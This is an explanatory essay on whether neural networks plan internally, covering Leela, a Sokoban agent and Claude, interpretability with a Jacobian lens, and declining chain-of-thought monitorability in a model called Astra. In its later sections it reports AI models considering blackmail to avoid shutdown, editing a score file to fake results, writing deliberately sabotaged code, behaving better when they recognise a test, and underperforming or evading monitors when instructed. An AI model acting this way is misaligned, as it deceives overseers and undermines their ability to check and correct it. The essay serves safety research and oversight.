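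Hubinger and colleagues again use humans as their example from nature. Evolution selected for the number of surviving descendants, yet people often decide not to have children. The researchers warn that the comparison wouldn't hold up under intense scrutiny and use it mainly as an illustration.

Among trained networks, the Sokoban agent shows a mild form of the gap. It favours the route that connects first over the one with the fewest steps, though the two usually coincide. A system can also fail in this way without having a goal. Leela's preference for safe play probably helped it in typical games but made it miss the winning move in unusual puzzles. A habit that works in training situations and fails elsewhere produces the same result as a pseudo-aligned goal, so bad behaviour in new situations is not evidence of a wrong goal.

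More varied training would help in both cases. If some of the training mazes had blue doors, an agent that looked for red things would lose reward and training would correct it. But this works only for differences that somebody has thought to include. Hubinger and colleagues describe a more troubling possibility called deceptive alignment, in which an advanced optimizer might understand what its training rewards and behave accordingly in order to pursue some other goal. Good results in training would then be weak evidence of its objective. This argument is theoretical, and none of the look-ahead experiments tests it. Deceptive alignment would require a system that represents its own training, which is far more than representing a rook move or a rhyme.

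### The output need not show it

The output of a forward pass, a move or a token, does not show how the network chose it. Leela could make the same knight sacrifice by following the line to mate or by recognizing a pattern. Written explanations are of limited help because they can describe a different process from the one the network used. When Claude was given a hinted answer to a problem involving a cosine, its written calculation ran forwards, but the graph of its activations ran backwards from the hint.

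Behaviour over a longer period reveals more. A plan that affects the world has to produce actions eventually, and Leela's second move usually makes the purpose of its first one clear. The maze agent's behaviour in the training mazes did not reveal its real objective. An observer would learn it in the first maze with blue doors, but only after the agent had gone to the wrong place.

A stronger objection is that a single pass may be too limited for long plans. Seven chess moves or one line of verse is very short compared with a plan for a project that takes days. If longer plans don't fit into the activations, a model has to write them down, where people can read them. How much this protects people depends on how much a system can do between written tokens and on whether its written reasoning contains what matters.

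### Why planning would matter for safeguards

Suppose training leaves a system with a flaw in how it handles a rare kind of request. If the system works by fixed responses, it gives a bad answer whenever such a request arrives. Developers who notice can train it on more examples of that kind. The flaw may be serious, but it doesn't adapt when the surroundings change.

A planner with a wrong goal can find a new way to reach it. When a new wall blocked the Sokoban agent's planned route, the agent found another route without further training. That detour was harmless and wanted, but a planner would treat a rule that blocks one way of reaching an outcome as the same kind of obstacle. Hubinger and colleagues make the general point that a system that optimizes at run time can adjust its actions immediately in a new situation, while training can correct the system only afterwards.

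Tests may not distinguish a system that follows heuristics from one that plans towards a goal, even though the two can behave differently when conditions change. Suppose each behaves badly in 1 of 1,000 test situations, the first because a heuristic is faulty and the second because its goal conflicts with the intended one only in that situation. If conditions change so that the planner's goal conflicts with the intended one in 300 of 1,000 situations, it will probably work skilfully towards the wrong outcome in most of those 300. The heuristic system may also get worse, but its errors needn't all push towards the same outcome, and many will simply be failures.

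Hubinger and colleagues mean this when they warn that a system's capabilities might generalize while its objective does not. One precaution they mention is to train many narrow systems, each for one service, because these would need less run-time search than one general system trained on everything. They leave open whether developers could do this and remain competitive.

Fixed responses can also cause serious harm, so proving that a system never plans would not show that it is safe. With such a proof, though, developers could learn more from testing the situations they expect.

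### Reasons for restraint

Very little of this argument applies to existing networks. The clearest evidence of look-ahead comes from board games and puzzles with exact rules, and the most carefully studied chess positions are a small selection of puzzles. The look-ahead found in these networks also covers only a short horizon. Researchers have not found a separable goal in either Leela or Claude, but nobody has searched thoroughly, so this is weak evidence that none exists.

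Look-ahead also doesn't always determine what a network does. In thousands of puzzles, Leela's learned preferences override a solution that appeared in a middle layer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* concludes that correctly identifying a model's algorithm may not be enough to predict its behaviour. It also mentions related findings in language models, where later layers replace a correct answer found in middle layers after misleading examples or because the model tends to agree with the user.

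This is only partly reassuring. A network that computes a solution but doesn't use it has an ability that its outputs don't reveal, and the paper notes that such abilities may surface when the inputs change. Steering Leela towards more aggressive play brought back most of the lost solutions, so anyone judging it by its original moves alone would have underestimated it.

#### Jenner's own assessment

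Jenner finds the chess results scientifically interesting but only mildly useful for AI safety. He told Filan that concern about catastrophic risk had partly motivated the project, and that in hindsight its effect on that risk was "probably not that amazing".

Jenner's main reason is that people who worry about learned search usually have in mind a general procedure with a compact objective, one that would pursue a different aim if somebody replaced the objective. He thinks Leela is quite unlikely to contain such a procedure, although the experiments didn't look for one. He also doubts that a vague understanding of an algorithm is of much direct use for safety, and knowing that Leela sometimes looks ahead is not enough to predict what it will do.

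One reader thought the work deserved more credit. If similar methods succeeded on a future system that plans in the real world, they might reveal the later actions that explain its present ones. People could then tell whether the system was preparing to seize power, even if they never found a general objective.

Jenner agreed that an explicit objective might matter less than he had suggested, but he listed several obstacles to this use:

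- Chess favours look-ahead more than many of the domains where people would want to understand a model's reasoning.
- The states and actions of chess are exactly defined, so researchers know what a future move looks like and where to search for it. A model of the real world would be much messier.
- Chess engines stronger than the network can supply the right reason for a move. For a realistic AI agent, researchers might not have a single example in which they know for certain why it acted.
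- The available understanding of Leela is too shallow. If Leela were pursuing some objective that merely goes along with winning most of the time, the published results would not have exposed it.

The last obstacle is the most telling because it concerns the question behind the argument for concern, and it arises in Leela, the network where researchers have had the most success. Jenner was reasonably optimistic that a lot more work on Leela could answer that question. He was less sure what such work should look like for language models, since they may plan quite differently.

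He still liked the idea of a general test for internal planning. If researchers could find out whether a model plans, and roughly where, they would know which part of it to study and where to intervene.

### What activations reveal that text does not

The Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's internal state promotes now or later, comes closer to this for language models. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer ℓ, they calculate

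$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction measures how a small change in the state h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final state at the same or a later position t′. The researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 texts. To read a state, they multiply it by this average and feed the result into the model's output head. They use an average because they want to find words that the model is ready to use in many contexts, including words it won't write in the current context.

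Only around 25 of these word directions are meaningfully active at once in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in its activations. The researchers compare them to a workspace, a small store of information that many other parts of the network can use.

#### Unwritten steps and a planned rhyme

Changing the words in this workspace changes what the model does. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 represents "spider" without writing it and answers 8. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps made the matching new answer rank first in 70 percent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

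Opus 4.5 also carried out a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, in one pass without writing the steps. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, and patching experiments confirmed the order. Like the earlier example with Dallas and Austin, this shows silent reasoning in dependent steps but not look-ahead, because 21 is an intermediate result and not a future action.

One example does involve a future word. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Sonnet 4.5 ended that line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, as backward planning requires, and a stored sound can't explain this because both words rhyme with "night". The result agrees with the rabbit experiment, which used an older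 model and a different method. But this is a single couplet, and because the researchers made the replacement at every position, a simple association between "light" and "morning" could have contributed.

Another test involved something closer to a decision. The model saw a series of choices between A and B, learned whether the latest one had made it "happy" or "sad", and had to answer with one letter. The prompt named both strategies, repeating and switching, but the lens strongly showed only the one that fitted the latest result. Swapping the two strategies reversed the choice. The activations therefore contain the chosen strategy before the model answers. In this test, they did not show how the model had weighed one strategy against the other, and a claim about search would need evidence of that step.

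Written reasoning can take over part of this work. When the researchers removed the most active word directions, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on school mathematics problems when it had to answer directly, but its performance fell considerably less when it could write out its steps. The same information can therefore be on the page or only in the activations, depending on what the model can write.

#### Reading a model during an audit

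The researchers also used the lens in safety tests. In one, Sonnet 4.5 managed a company's email and read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model had written a word, the lens showed "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail", and also "fake" and "fictional".

In 180 ordinary runs, the model never attempted blackmail. The researchers then removed the directions for test-related words such as "fake" and "fictional". After that, the model said it was in a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in the great majority of runs, often on ethical grounds. This is fairly good evidence that recognizing a test contributed to its good behaviour, although removing more than two dozen directions at once could also have disturbed its judgement in other ways.

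The word "blackmail" by itself shows much less. The emails describe an affair and a threat, and any attentive reader would think of blackmail without considering it as an option. The researchers interpret the words as the model's own deliberation about coercion, but the same words would appear if the model had only understood the situation. A list of active concepts doesn't show how they relate to each other, so it can't distinguish a model considering blackmail from one recognizing that somebody might commit it.

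Other cases are easier to interpret because the model was already doing something wrong. During an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided on the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. These activations suggest that the model represented the change as deceptive, which would be hard to establish from the edit alone.

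Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a model whose training by colleagues led it to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary programming requests, where the model's output could look unremarkable, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its response. It showed no such words in an unmodified model. This supports the premise that a harmful tendency can be present without showing in the output. But researchers had deliberately introduced the tendency, and the words don't show that the model uses an objective to compare possible programs.

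#### What the lens misses

A model can have a hidden plan even if the lens shows none. The lens is limited to single tokens and, more importantly, to this workspace, and a model can do a good deal without using the workspace. For example, Claude uses a character count to break lines at a fixed width. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found practically no trace of the count in the lens while Claude continued a fixed-width text, and changing the number directions didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked Claude for the count, the number appeared in the lens, and changing it changed the answer.

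So the model was using the count all along, in a form the lens doesn't detect. The researchers acknowledge that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might also bypass the workspace. Practised look-ahead could do the same. Leela, for example, stores its future moves by square, in a form unrelated to words.

According to Anthropic's summary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know what determines which information enters the workspace.

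### Less informative written reasoning

Developers currently rely heavily on reading chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The accompanying model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease as "substantial".

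Most of the evidence comes from adversarial tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection. In these tests, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside text about something else, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

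These results don't show that Astra plans in its activations. A chain of thought can lack incriminating information because the model worked out a harmful step silently, because the step was a habit that needed no working out, or because the model reasoned about it only briefly and left it out of the text. A monitor that reads only text can't distinguish these cases. To show unwritten planning, researchers would have to find a future action represented in the activations, change that representation, and see the present action change, as they did with the Sokoban agent's routes. OpenAI's overview reports no such experiment.

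Although Astra is less monitorable, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Some of that drop could reflect weaker monitoring if the flagging relied partly on chains of thought, but in OpenAI's other tests, Astra was also better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment beyond monitoring its chain of thought.

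#### More steps between written tokens

Astra's design may also affect how much it can compute before it writes. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...*, reports that part of the network is a looped transformer, in which a block of layers processes its own output several times before the model produces a token.

A loop weakens the argument that long plans must be written down, because the number of successive steps per token no longer depends only on the number of layers. The Sokoban agents have a similar loop, and they solved more levels when they had extra internal steps. Hubinger and colleagues predicted in 2019 that networks able to store intermediate results and keep working on them would be more likely to develop optimization of their own.

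However, a model with more room for computation won't necessarily learn to use it for planning, and the available evidence doesn't show what Astra's loops compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the company had limited looping so that the model's reasoning remains legible. He expects that monitoring may become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on such changes in architecture.

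Several of the experts Kahn interviewed or quoted were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. Other companies might use much more looping, partly because it can save a large share of the computing cost. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard, with precise technical specifications, on how readable a model's reasoning must remain. For a looped model, such a standard would have to cover how many rounds the model may run between written tokens.
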